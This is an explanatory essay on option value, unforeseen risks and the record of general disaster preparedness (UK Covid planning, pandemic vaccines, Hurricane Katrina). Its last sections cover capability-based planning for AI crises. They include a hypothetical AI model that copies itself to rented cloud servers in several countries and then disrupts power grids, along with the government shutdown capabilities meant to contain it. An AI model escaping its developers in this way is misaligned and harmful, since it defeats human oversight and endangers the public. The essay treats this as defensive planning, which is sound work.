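In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how planners should treat irreversible choices, such as developing a wilderness. If planners will learn more later, a reversible choice has an extra benefit, because they can act on what they learn. This benefit, now usually called *option value*, exists even for planners who don't mind risk.

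Suppose a government is writing a rule for a new technology. A fixed rule is worth 10 if nothing unforeseen happens and −20 if something does. A revisable rule costs more to run, so it is worth only 8 if nothing unforeseen happens, but it is worth 0 after a surprise because the government can change it. If the chance of a surprise is q, the fixed rule is worth 10 − 30q on average and the revisable rule 8 − 8q. The revisable rule is better once q exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

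In general, the threshold is the loss from flexibility when there is no surprise, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from flexibility after a surprise. Here that is 2/(2 + 20), or 1 in 11. The threshold is low because the gain is ten times the loss, but it rises quickly if the government is slow to revise the rule. If the government revised the rule in time after only half of all surprises, and got −20 after the rest, the threshold would be 1 in 6. If it did so after only one in ten, the threshold would be 1 in 2.

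For foreseeable events, a government could get much of the same benefit from a fixed rule that said what to do in each case. It cannot write such a rule for an event nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) describes a test based on this difference and credits it to the economist Evan Piermont. If someone can choose any conditional plan she can think of but would still pay to put off choosing, she expects to think of new possibilities later.

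### Where do the payoffs come from?

The government in the example did not need to describe the surprise, but it did need a probability and two payoffs. Dekel and colleagues' agent also behaves as if she had a complete list, but of ways she might later rank her options, not of events. They acknowledge in their 2001 paper that if she foresees every possible payoff, perhaps nothing is truly unforeseen. They leave the question open because the theorem describes only her choices, and she may have no such list in her head.

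A more practical weakness is that none of these theorems implies that anyone should value flexibility. Someone who feels sure what she will want, and places no value on keeping an option open, satisfies all three of Kreps's axioms and is therefore consistent, even if she is badly overconfident.

A planner could instead add a *catch-all* state, "something else happens", to the table. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a state covering every other way the world might be, because that would require some idea of the full range of possibilities. They accept a more modest version, which covers whatever the planner suspects she has left out. She might estimate its probability from how often surprises have upset similar plans. The payoff is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens and on what she has done beforehand.

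Ghirardato's *Coping With Ignorance* models a planner who knows that her states are too coarse, so an action can have several possible results in one state. She weighs the worst result against the best according to how pessimistic she is. In the Haiti example, the investment pays either −100 or 10 whatever the weather. If she puts weight w on the worst result, she values the investment at 10 − 110w, so in dry weather she would rather save once w exceeds 1 in 55. This weight reflects her pessimism and takes the place of the missing probability. She also has to know that −100 is the worst possible result, and nobody knows the worst that an unlisted challenge could bring.

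As Steele and Stefánsson report, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø showed in 2017 that if a person's choices are sufficiently consistent, an observer can work out from them how good or bad she expects an unknown outcome to be. This reveals only her expectation, which could be wrong.

Surprises can also turn a useful capacity into a harmful one. Suppose somebody abuses the power to revise the rule in a quarter of surprises, and the revisable rule's payoff in those cases is −40 instead of 0. Its average payoff after a surprise falls to −10, and the threshold probability of a surprise above which it is the better choice rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. If abuse followed half of surprises, the average would be −20, the same as for the fixed rule, and the revisable rule would never be the better choice. Supporters of general preparation therefore need to argue that the capacities they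 favour would help after most surprises, or at least after the worst ones. That is easier to argue for ozone measurements, which could hardly have made a crisis worse, than for emergency powers, which easily could.

### What to believe after a surprise

After a surprise, a planner has to decide which of her old beliefs to keep. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 60% chance that her landlord will raise the rent and a 40% chance that he won't. She then realises that he might sell the flat, and gives that a 20% chance. Under the rule, her other two probabilities become 48% and 32%, still in a ratio of three to two.

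Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. When the tenant thinks of a sale, it may also occur to her that her landlord needs money, which would make a higher rent more likely relative to an unchanged one. They distinguish two ways awareness grows. In *expansion*, a new possibility is added to the old ones, as the sale was. In *refinement*, an old possibility splits into several, as when the tenant realises that the cost of buying depends on future interest rates. CFCs were largely a case of refinement, since chemists had always known that the gas would escape into the air but hadn't asked what it would do there.

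If becoming aware of a new possibility can upset old probabilities in this way, a planner may have to redo even careful work on the challenges she has listed. Steele and Stefánsson think she can prepare for that by learning which kinds of decision tend to bring surprises, even though she cannot predict what she will become aware of. In the 1920s Australia released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked. In 1935 growers released cane toads to eat the beetles in their sugar cane, and the toads became a pest themselves. A conservationist who knows both cases can assume that the next imported species may do something she hasn't thought of, and test it in an enclosure first.

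### Could unawareness leave altruists without guidance?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about altruism under uncertainty, thinks all such estimates are too arbitrary to use when the goal is *impartial altruism*, which means doing the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) replaces the single expected value of an action with a range. Each value in the range comes from one reasonable way of evaluating the outcomes that the altruist can picture only vaguely or not at all. If one action does better than another on some of these evaluations and worse on others, the altruist has no justification for preferring either.

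The two rules for the new technology illustrate this. Suppose the chance of a surprise is 1 in 2. If abuse follows a quarter of surprises, the revisable rule is better by 4 on average, but if abuse follows three quarters, it is worse by 6. If no evidence favours any rate of abuse within that range, DiGiovanni would say the rules are incomparable. This differs from being equally good, because a small improvement to one rule would not make it better than the other.

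DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to prefer an action on impartial grounds, one needs a reason to think that an idealised version of oneself, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, one has no such reason if one's picture of the consequences is coarse enough. Third, for any two actions, people's picture of the consequences across the whole future is that coarse. It follows from these premises that impartial altruism never gives a reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni supports the third premise with the many occasions on which altruists have discovered a consideration that reversed their earlier conclusions. He also argues that leaving the problem to better-informed successors does not avoid it, since nobody can tell whether doing so would have good effects overall. If he is right,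 impartial altruism gives no more support to general preparation than to work on listed challenges.

However, DiGiovanni limits the argument to very far-reaching goals. He thinks people can trust their judgement where they understand how an action works and have succeeded in similar cases, and that honesty or compassion can guide them even when impartial altruism cannot. A health ministry preparing for the next ten years has a much narrower goal, so the argument may not apply to its choices. But in a compressed century it would have less of the understanding and experience that DiGiovanni requires.

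One common reply is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out, so people need only weigh the effects they can foresee. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which is larger is no reason to think they are equal. Richard Yetter Chappell replies differently in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). He accepts that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, but not that nobody could ever reach a reasonable view. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad from an impartial standpoint than that all three premises are true. He also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. He calls this common sense and offers little evidence for it, and the twentieth century has examples on both sides. CFCs spared households from poisonous refrigerants but later damaged the ozone layer, while penicillin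 has remained an enormous benefit despite bacterial resistance.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that some options can still be compared even if DiGiovanni's premises are true. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of evaluating the future. Action A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C is worth 4 on both. DiGiovanni's rule cannot rank C against A or against B. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 on average on both evaluations, which is more than C, so an altruist has an impartial reason not to choose C.

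Thornley's essay won a competition for critiques of the argument. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition attracted 76 entries on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The three judges wrote that they had not changed their minds significantly, though one of them was DiGiovanni himself. In comments published with the *Results*, one judge called Thornley's argument neat but objected that being best on one evaluation is very thin support for an action that may look terrible on another.

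Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under DiGiovanni's rule a single dissenting evaluation can prevent an otherwise clear verdict. He proposed measuring how strongly the evaluations favour one action, for instance by dividing the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If one action's value lies between −2 and 10 and another's between −2 and 2, the score is 4/8, or 0.5, in favour of the first. One judge doubted that anyone could say where such ranges end, which would make the score uncertain too.

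The other second-place essay defended *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects one cannot evaluate and deciding based on the rest. In its version, an action is preferable if it is better for some particular person and, as far as one can tell, worse for nobody. That might favour preparation with clear benefits for people alive today, such as a better health service. But two of the judges doubted that bracketing would give much guidance in practice. One of them wrote that even a donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

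## Did general preparation work when disasters differed from the plan?

Governments have a long record of disasters that differed from the plan, and they can check which preparations still helped. The best-known argument that general preparations should do better comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) compared two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it, while *resilience* means coping with harms after they occur and learning from them. Wildavsky thought that a society facing mostly unpredicted dangers should rely mainly on resilience.

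Wildavsky and his son Adam argue in *Risk and Safety* that to guard against harm in advance, planners must know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. They rarely know all three. People can also imagine endless harms, so a society that guards against every one will spend most of its effort on things that never happen. Wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and competent organisations, by contrast, can be used for whatever problem arises.

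The sociologist James Short reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) and picked out two further steps in Wildavsky's argument. The first is that the same things bring both safety and harm, so banning a new product also gives up any safety it would have brought. The second is that a system can adapt as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A government that protects every firm and town from failure leaves the whole society out of practice at adapting. Wildavsky concluded that anticipation should come first only when planners can predict a danger and also know what to do about it.

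Wildavsky's distinction is about when a society acts, not how many problems its preparation fits. A network of disease laboratories is general preparation, even though it can stop an epidemic before it spreads. A stockpile of one influenza drug is used only after an emergency begins, but it is targeted preparation.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if someone survives the error and can correct it. Short objected that damage to the natural world may be approaching the point where nature cannot recover. Suppose a society runs a hundred trials, each with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster. It has about a 37% chance of getting through all of them, and it learns nothing along the way that would improve its odds, because the only failure it could learn from is the disaster itself.

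This also weakens one of Wildavsky's main pieces of evidence. He argued that because people have become safer even as new hazards appeared, the benefits of new technology must outweigh the dangers. But any society able to look back on its record has avoided the disasters that would have ended it. Short added that much of the improvement in safety came from governments monitoring public health, which is closer to anticipation than to trial and error. He also noted that the people who suffer from an error are often not those who gain from the trial.

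Wildavsky accepted part of the objection years before he wrote *Searching for Safety*. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely threats and the most dangerous ones, and dealing with the rest as they came. In *Searching for Safety*, he also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

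The concession covers dangers that somebody has listed. If a danger is both unlisted and irreversible, people can neither set out to prevent it nor recover from it. For such dangers, the most useful part of the letter is probably its argument for variety. Wildavsky wanted a country to draw on many sources of energy, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had begun to dominate, so that no single failure could cut off the whole supply. Variety protects people only if the parts fail independently, and Short warned that in complex, closely linked systems they often fail together. In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for dangers of this kind and found them about equally suitable.

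### A country that had planned for influenza

Covid-19 tested these ideas in nearly every country at once. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the world's best-prepared countries. Heather Hallett, the former judge who leads the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called this belief dangerously mistaken in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) and said the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

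According to the *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the UK government's 2019 risk assessment contained two main scenarios for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease that would kill 200. Covid-19 was a new disease, and official figures put UK deaths involving it at over 225,000 by June 2023. The health department had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Officials assumed that the influenza plan would cover anything larger, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

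The claim that this preparation would transfer turned out to be wrong. The 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. It therefore aimed to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks, and the government never built a large-scale system to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them. A separate programme for rare and deadly diseases such as Ebola did trace contacts, but only for small outbreaks. Its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Neither approach suited Covid-19, and ministers abandoned the influenza strategy almost at once. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that the government improvised lockdown during the emergency, with no guidelines on when to use it.

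The government had nearly found the gap. In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 imaginary patients and about 650 contacts. They drew up twelve actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody took responsibility for the list, and the health department completed neither the briefing nor the comparison. Eight months later more than 950 people took part in an influenza exercise. Its conclusion was that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Ministers set up a board to fix the problems, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

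Some witnesses called the pandemic a "black swan", a catastrophe no one could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had made a large coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Specialists therefore knew about the hazard, but a ministry had left it off its list. Covid-19 was also fairly similar to the disease in the plan, so the plan's failure is a reason to doubt that preparation will transfer to much stranger events.

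However, the plan was poor even for influenza. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, thought that giving up on containment was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. If so, the plan would also have failed against severe influenza, and its failure against Covid is weaker evidence about whether preparing for one disaster helps with another. Hancock had a reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, but the inquiry's account of the missing testing and tracing supports him.

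### What helped instead

South Korea and Taiwan did better with preparations made for a different disease. During the 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people. It then added hospital isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories so that they could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had drawn similar lessons from SARS. In early 2020 both countries found cases, traced contacts and isolated people within days. By the end of 2021 South Korea, which has about three-quarters of the UK's population, had recorded fewer than 6,000 Covid deaths, compared with about 150,000 in the UK. Strict border controls and public cooperation also contributed to the difference.

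These countries had prepared for a listed challenge, but most of what they built would work against many infections. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities are useful in all of them. The senior official at the health department said the department had relied too much on plans. Both men were speaking about a plan that everyone already knew had failed.

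The UK did benefit greatly from one general capacity, its health service's existing network for running clinical trials in hospitals across the country. In March 2020 Oxford researchers used it to start the RECOVERY trial, which compared possible treatments for Covid-19. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial assigned treatments at random, so the evidence for the drug is much stronger than a comparison of countries could be. Without the network, the researchers would have needed far longer to recruit enough patients.

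Wealth helped too, as Wildavsky would have predicted. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic, but the government could borrow enough to pay people to stay at home. It expects the total cost to exceed £376 billion. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, credited the repair of the public finances for this ability to borrow. But two experts on health inequality, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, told the inquiry that the country had entered the pandemic with its public services depleted. Sound finances and spare hospital capacity are both general preparations, and a government that saves money by running hospitals close to full gives up spare capacity to improve its finances.

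Hallett wants risk assessments to cover a wider range of scenarios, but she also recommends more general measures, such as having outsiders challenge official thinking and holding a national exercise at least every three years. Her most important recommendation was an independent statutory body for emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* gives a deadline of twelve months for setting up an interim version. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, ministers avoided committing to that body in their January 2025 reply. They also kept the system of putting one department in charge of each kind of emergency, though they agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role.

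In autumn 2025 the UK government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. In 2026 it replaced its influenza strategy with one for pandemics in general. In *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, HEFMA, an association of health-service estates managers, puts the investment behind the strategy at about £1 billion. The government presents the strategy as a way to build capabilities for different scenarios by 2030, and leaves the details of any response to other documents. It has promised the full report on Pegasus by winter 2026, though after 2016 acting on such reports was harder than producing them.

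### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

Comparisons between countries can test preparation more widely. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the UK second, but both then had very high death tolls from COVID-19.

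Early studies found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security index did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) reports a weak correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their deaths per million up to July 2020. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and this one should be negative if preparation worked.) *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the UK and the main countries of the European Union for longer, and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The index had not changed, so a study that ended in mid-2020 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that ended a year later.

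Differences between countries also distorted the first results. Countries with good laboratories count more of their Covid deaths. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus reached many of them sooner. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that these differences explained most of the apparent harm from being well prepared. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows how the result changes as researchers correct for these differences. Each ratio below compares death rates 300 days after each country's first case, for countries with the same income whose index scores differ by 10%. A ratio below 1 means that the better-prepared country had fewer deaths.

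| Measure of Covid deaths | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

With both corrections, the better-prepared country had about 10% fewer deaths, with a range from almost 20% fewer to no difference. At the 100-day mark, the difference was larger, at 16%. That fits the idea that preparation matters most at the start, before other countries catch up.

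Another careful study, published in the *Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, reached a different conclusion. It covered 177 countries, estimated true infections up to September 2021, and adjusted for age when comparing death rates among infected people. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either infections or those death rates, but countries with higher trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by about 40%. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

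A year later, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reanalysed the index in *BMJ Global Health*, using age-adjusted estimates of all excess deaths, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the result disappeared when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which depend more heavily on the deaths that countries report.

These studies are good enough to reject the early suggestion that preparedness made matters worse, but they cannot show how many lives a country would save by raising its score. There are fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in many ways, including wealth, geography and politics, so no statistical adjustment can separate all the causes. The effect of trust is also hard to isolate, since people may trust a government because it already works well. The index also measures what a country could do, which its leaders may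 not do.

### How earlier research sped up the vaccines

The vaccines are better evidence of transfer because readers can trace each step from the earlier work to the later result. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike's shape before fusion, but the protein easily flips into its later shape. Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues had faced the same problem with RSV, a common respiratory virus. In 2017 they reported that replacing two amino acids in the MERS spike with stiffer ones held it in the earlier shape.

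When Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, the researchers could make the same two changes at the matching places. Graham's institute and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine uses the same changes.

Both vaccines deliver their instructions as messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells read to make the spike. Ordinary synthetic mRNA sets off inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who were not working on coronaviruses, found that altering one of its chemical letters largely prevented this. A third company, CureVac, used the stabilised spike but left the mRNA unaltered, and its vaccine was only 48% effective, compared with about 95% for the other two. CureVac also used a smaller dose and faced newer variants, so the chemistry may not explain the whole gap.

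The vaccines depended on both the spike research, which was targeted work that transferred to a close relative, and the mRNA research, which was general. Governments also paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials produced answers quickly. Even so, the first approval of a fully tested vaccine, in the UK, came almost eleven months after the release of the genome. Research does not always succeed like this, and four decades of targeted work on HIV have not produced a vaccine.

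In 2018 the World Health Organization added *Disease X* to its list of research priorities, as a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by something not yet known to infect people. Hallett's report counts Covid-19 as a Disease X. The placeholder does nothing by itself, but researchers have since developed a method of preparing for such diseases. They choose one or two viruses from each family known to infect humans, work out which part of the virus a vaccine should copy, and take trial vaccines through early tests. If a related virus then appears, they can adapt the design. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds much of this research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

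The method is practical because there are far fewer virus families than viruses. Mammals and birds may carry about 750,000 undescribed viruses that could infect people, but these belong to only about 25 families. The method would help much less against a virus from an unexpected family, or one like HIV, against which no vaccine design has worked. It also depends on steady funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

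### All-hazards planning and Hurricane Katrina

American emergency planners had adopted general preparation as official policy long before the pandemic. Under the *all-hazards approach*, a government prepares for the tasks common to most disasters, such as warning, moving and sheltering people and keeping responders in touch. It then adds short supplements for particular hazards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) promoted this approach from the early 1980s.

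After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government kept the approach in name but concentrated on terrorism. In 2003 FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department worked out what responders needed from fifteen National Planning Scenarios, of which twelve were terrorist attacks and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. In July 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders that year went to programmes focused on terrorism. But it also judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list would be useful in any kind of emergency, so on paper, preparation for terrorism should have transferred well to other disasters.

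Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast a few weeks later, on 29 August. The levees around New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and more than a thousand people died. Radios and telephones stopped working over a wide area. Tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre with too little food and water, while officials argued over who was in charge. The department had meant to strengthen general capacities that included communication, supplies and command.

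The government had foreseen a storm like Katrina, and not only as one of the fifteen scenarios. In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise in which an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. As in the UK, the government failed to follow up, and officials had not finished turning the results into plans when Katrina came. Katrina is therefore little evidence about how preparation works against dangers nobody foresaw, but it does show that a list of capabilities can look general and still fail in the first large disaster.

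Two parts of the response went well. Louisiana had revised its evacuation plan after traffic jams during a hurricane the year before, and more than a million people drove out in time, using both sides of the motorways. This targeted preparation did little for the many residents without cars. The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people. It had moved its aircraft and boats out of the storm's path beforehand. Its crews all train to the same standard, so people from different bases could fly together, and they can act without waiting for orders. They were also well practised from carrying out rescues all year round.

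Backup power is useful in many kinds of disaster, but whether it works still depends on details. Several New Orleans hospitals had put generators or electrical switches where the floodwater reached them. In the London blackout of August 2003, according to Lodge's *The Public Management of Risk*, hospitals had emergency generators but had not stored diesel to run them. Lodge argues that any strategy for managing risk has blind spots when used alone, and that governments should have people with different outlooks criticise each other's plans. A day-long test of the generators would have revealed the missing diesel, even if nobody had predicted the blackout.

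### How far does the evidence carry over to AI?

The evidence is strongest for research that explains how a whole class of threats works and for organisations that already do a similar job every day, as with the vaccines, the RECOVERY trial and the Coast Guard. There is also good evidence from South Korea and Taiwan for laboratories that can expand quickly, though those countries' results could have other explanations. The evidence for public trust is only correlational, and nobody knows how to raise trust quickly. Written plans, exercises without follow-up and national scores have little to recommend them.

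In every clear success, the preparation was general only within one field. Work on MERS helped against another coronavirus, and crews used to rescuing sailors could also rescue people from rooftops. The evidence therefore applies most directly if AI brings familiar kinds of harm in new forms, such as an engineered virus from a known family. It is much weaker for challenges that don't closely resemble past ones, including the conceptual discoveries that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Successes that depended on how an organisation works might carry over furthest, because people who are allowed to act on their own judgement, and who check whether the last exercise changed anything, would be useful against almost any hazard.

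Speed is a further difficulty. Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine, but if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, those eleven months would bring about nine years' worth of ordinary change. Nearly everyone also survived the pandemic and could learn from it. If the first serious mistake with advanced AI were irreversible, as some researchers fear, even a society that was very good at recovering from disasters could have no chance to recover.

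## What would help a government meet an AI crisis it had not predicted?

The UK prepared for influenza before Covid-19 because influenza topped its official list of national risks. Officials had ranked possible disasters by likelihood and potential harm, and prepared mainly for those near the top. Researchers call this *predict-then-act* planning. It suits river floods, because there are long records of how often they happen, but not advanced AI, because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when.

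The rules for making such a list can also keep AI off it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the analysis behind the public list, requires an estimate of likelihood. Officials leave out emerging risks more than two years away and any they judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. They also class AI as a chronic risk, one that slowly makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. An official worried about an AI system escaping its developer's control could not give a likelihood that her colleagues would accept, because there is no agreed estimate.

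Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways that predict-then-act planning goes wrong. People may disagree about the forecast and do nothing, or agree on it and build a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. The alternative is to ask which capabilities would be useful in many different futures, which people can often agree on even when they disagree about what will happen.

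### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method of this kind is *Robust Decision Making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, designed for decisions under deep uncertainty and set out in 2003.

Planners first agree on their goals, the strategies open to them and the facts they are unsure about, and usually build a computer model that links all three. They test every strategy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain facts. A strategy's *regret* in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any strategy achieved there. A robust strategy has fairly small regret in most futures, even if it is rarely the best.

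Next, planners look for what a strategy's failures have in common. RAND researchers tested the long-term plan of a water supplier east of Los Angeles and found that it did badly mainly when a much drier climate coincided with less rain soaking into the ground and a drop in imported supplies. Planners can then redesign the strategy and test it against the futures again. They discuss likelihood only at the end, by asking how probable the bad conditions would have to be before another strategy became the better choice.

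Suppose a government can afford one of three preparations, and scores how well each would work in three crises, out of 10.

| Preparation | Cyberattack | Engineered virus | Escaped AI model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence team | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Stockpile of masks | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| General crisis unit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The crisis unit is best in only one column, but its score is never far below the best. If the virus and the escaped model are equally likely, the cyber team is the better choice only when the chance of a cyberattack exceeds one half. Officials who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree that it is below one half. They could also consider whether adding two cyber specialists to the crisis unit would raise its score from 6 to 8. But the conclusion depends on the scores. If the crisis unit scored 3 everywhere because its staff knew too little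 about each subject, its largest regret would be 6 and it would have almost no advantage.

### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues, in an AI governance programme at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, applied these principles to AI crises. No computer model can simulate how a government would handle an escaped AI system, so they had people rate each capability against each scenario.

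They began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each they chose three *axes*, or questions with two possible answers. The axes for cyber threats are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, they kept the second axis and replaced the other two with whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has already begun to improve itself repeatedly.

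Three axes give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario for each, choosing the most severe where several fitted. It wanted the scenarios to be as varied as possible, whatever their likelihood, to avoid the bias towards terrorism in the American scenarios from before Hurricane Katrina. Four kinds of threat with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations may have no scenario.

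The team defined a *capability* as a function that a government can apply to a target. Applying "contain" to "compute", for example, means being able to cut off the computers on which a dangerous system is running. They listed 65 such pairs. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each one, which the team calls gates, and then score it on two scales:

- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
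- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it?
- **Effectiveness:** from 1, for no noticeable difference, to 3, for changing the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities:** from 1, for money and effort only, to 3, for harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

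The answers stay separate because a single total would make a capability that is highly effective and highly damaging look the same as one that is mediocre in both respects. A government then picks a decision rule that suits its aims and ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each satisfies the rule.

### An escaped model, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Suppose this happens on a Monday. On Wednesday the cloud company notices strange activity and tells the government. By Saturday the model has copied itself to servers in three countries, and it later disrupts power supplies across several continents. On the team's axes, the capability is concentrated, the harm is tangible and the AI has not begun to improve itself repeatedly. The severity is 2 on the team's three-point scale, which means a global catastrophe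 that does not threaten human survival.

A rater considering the power to cut off computers must first decide when the government would use it. Under the team's instructions, this is the earliest moment when action is needed, a government with the power would know to act, and the action could reach its target. That moment is Wednesday, because nobody knows about the escape on Monday and the rater must assume that any capabilities that would have helped earlier, such as a government monitoring system, are missing.

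On Wednesday, every escaped copy is on one company's servers, so a shutdown would end the crisis and scores 3 for effectiveness. The shutdown is also necessary, because nothing else would work. It scores 2 for externalities because other customers would lose their services. To judge whether the government could improvise, the rater asks how long it could wait before the measure became less effective. The government has until Saturday, which is not enough time to pass an emergency law and work out which servers to switch off, so the power to order a shutdown fails the deployable gate.

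*Institutional mobilisation* here means getting the right agencies to work together under one lead. It scores 2 for effectiveness because it helps but does not stop the model. The response would still fail without it. It requires only effort, and ministers could probably manage it by Saturday.

| Decision rule | What it requires | Cutting off computers | Mobilising institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
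| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Yes | No |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | No | Yes |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case | As load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival | No | No |

The deployable gate is separate from the five rules and identifies which useful capabilities a government has to build before a crisis. In this example, both capabilities satisfy three of the rules, but only the power to cut off computers has to exist before Monday.

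### What the pilot found

The team tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They treat the results as illustrations because they did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. To cover all 65, a single rater would have to assess 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario.

Institutional mobilisation and joint international action came first under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Mobilisation met that rule in just 4% of scenarios, so coordination seems to help a little in almost every crisis but seldom to end one. Containing deployment, which means stopping the use of an AI system already in service, met the rule in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability.

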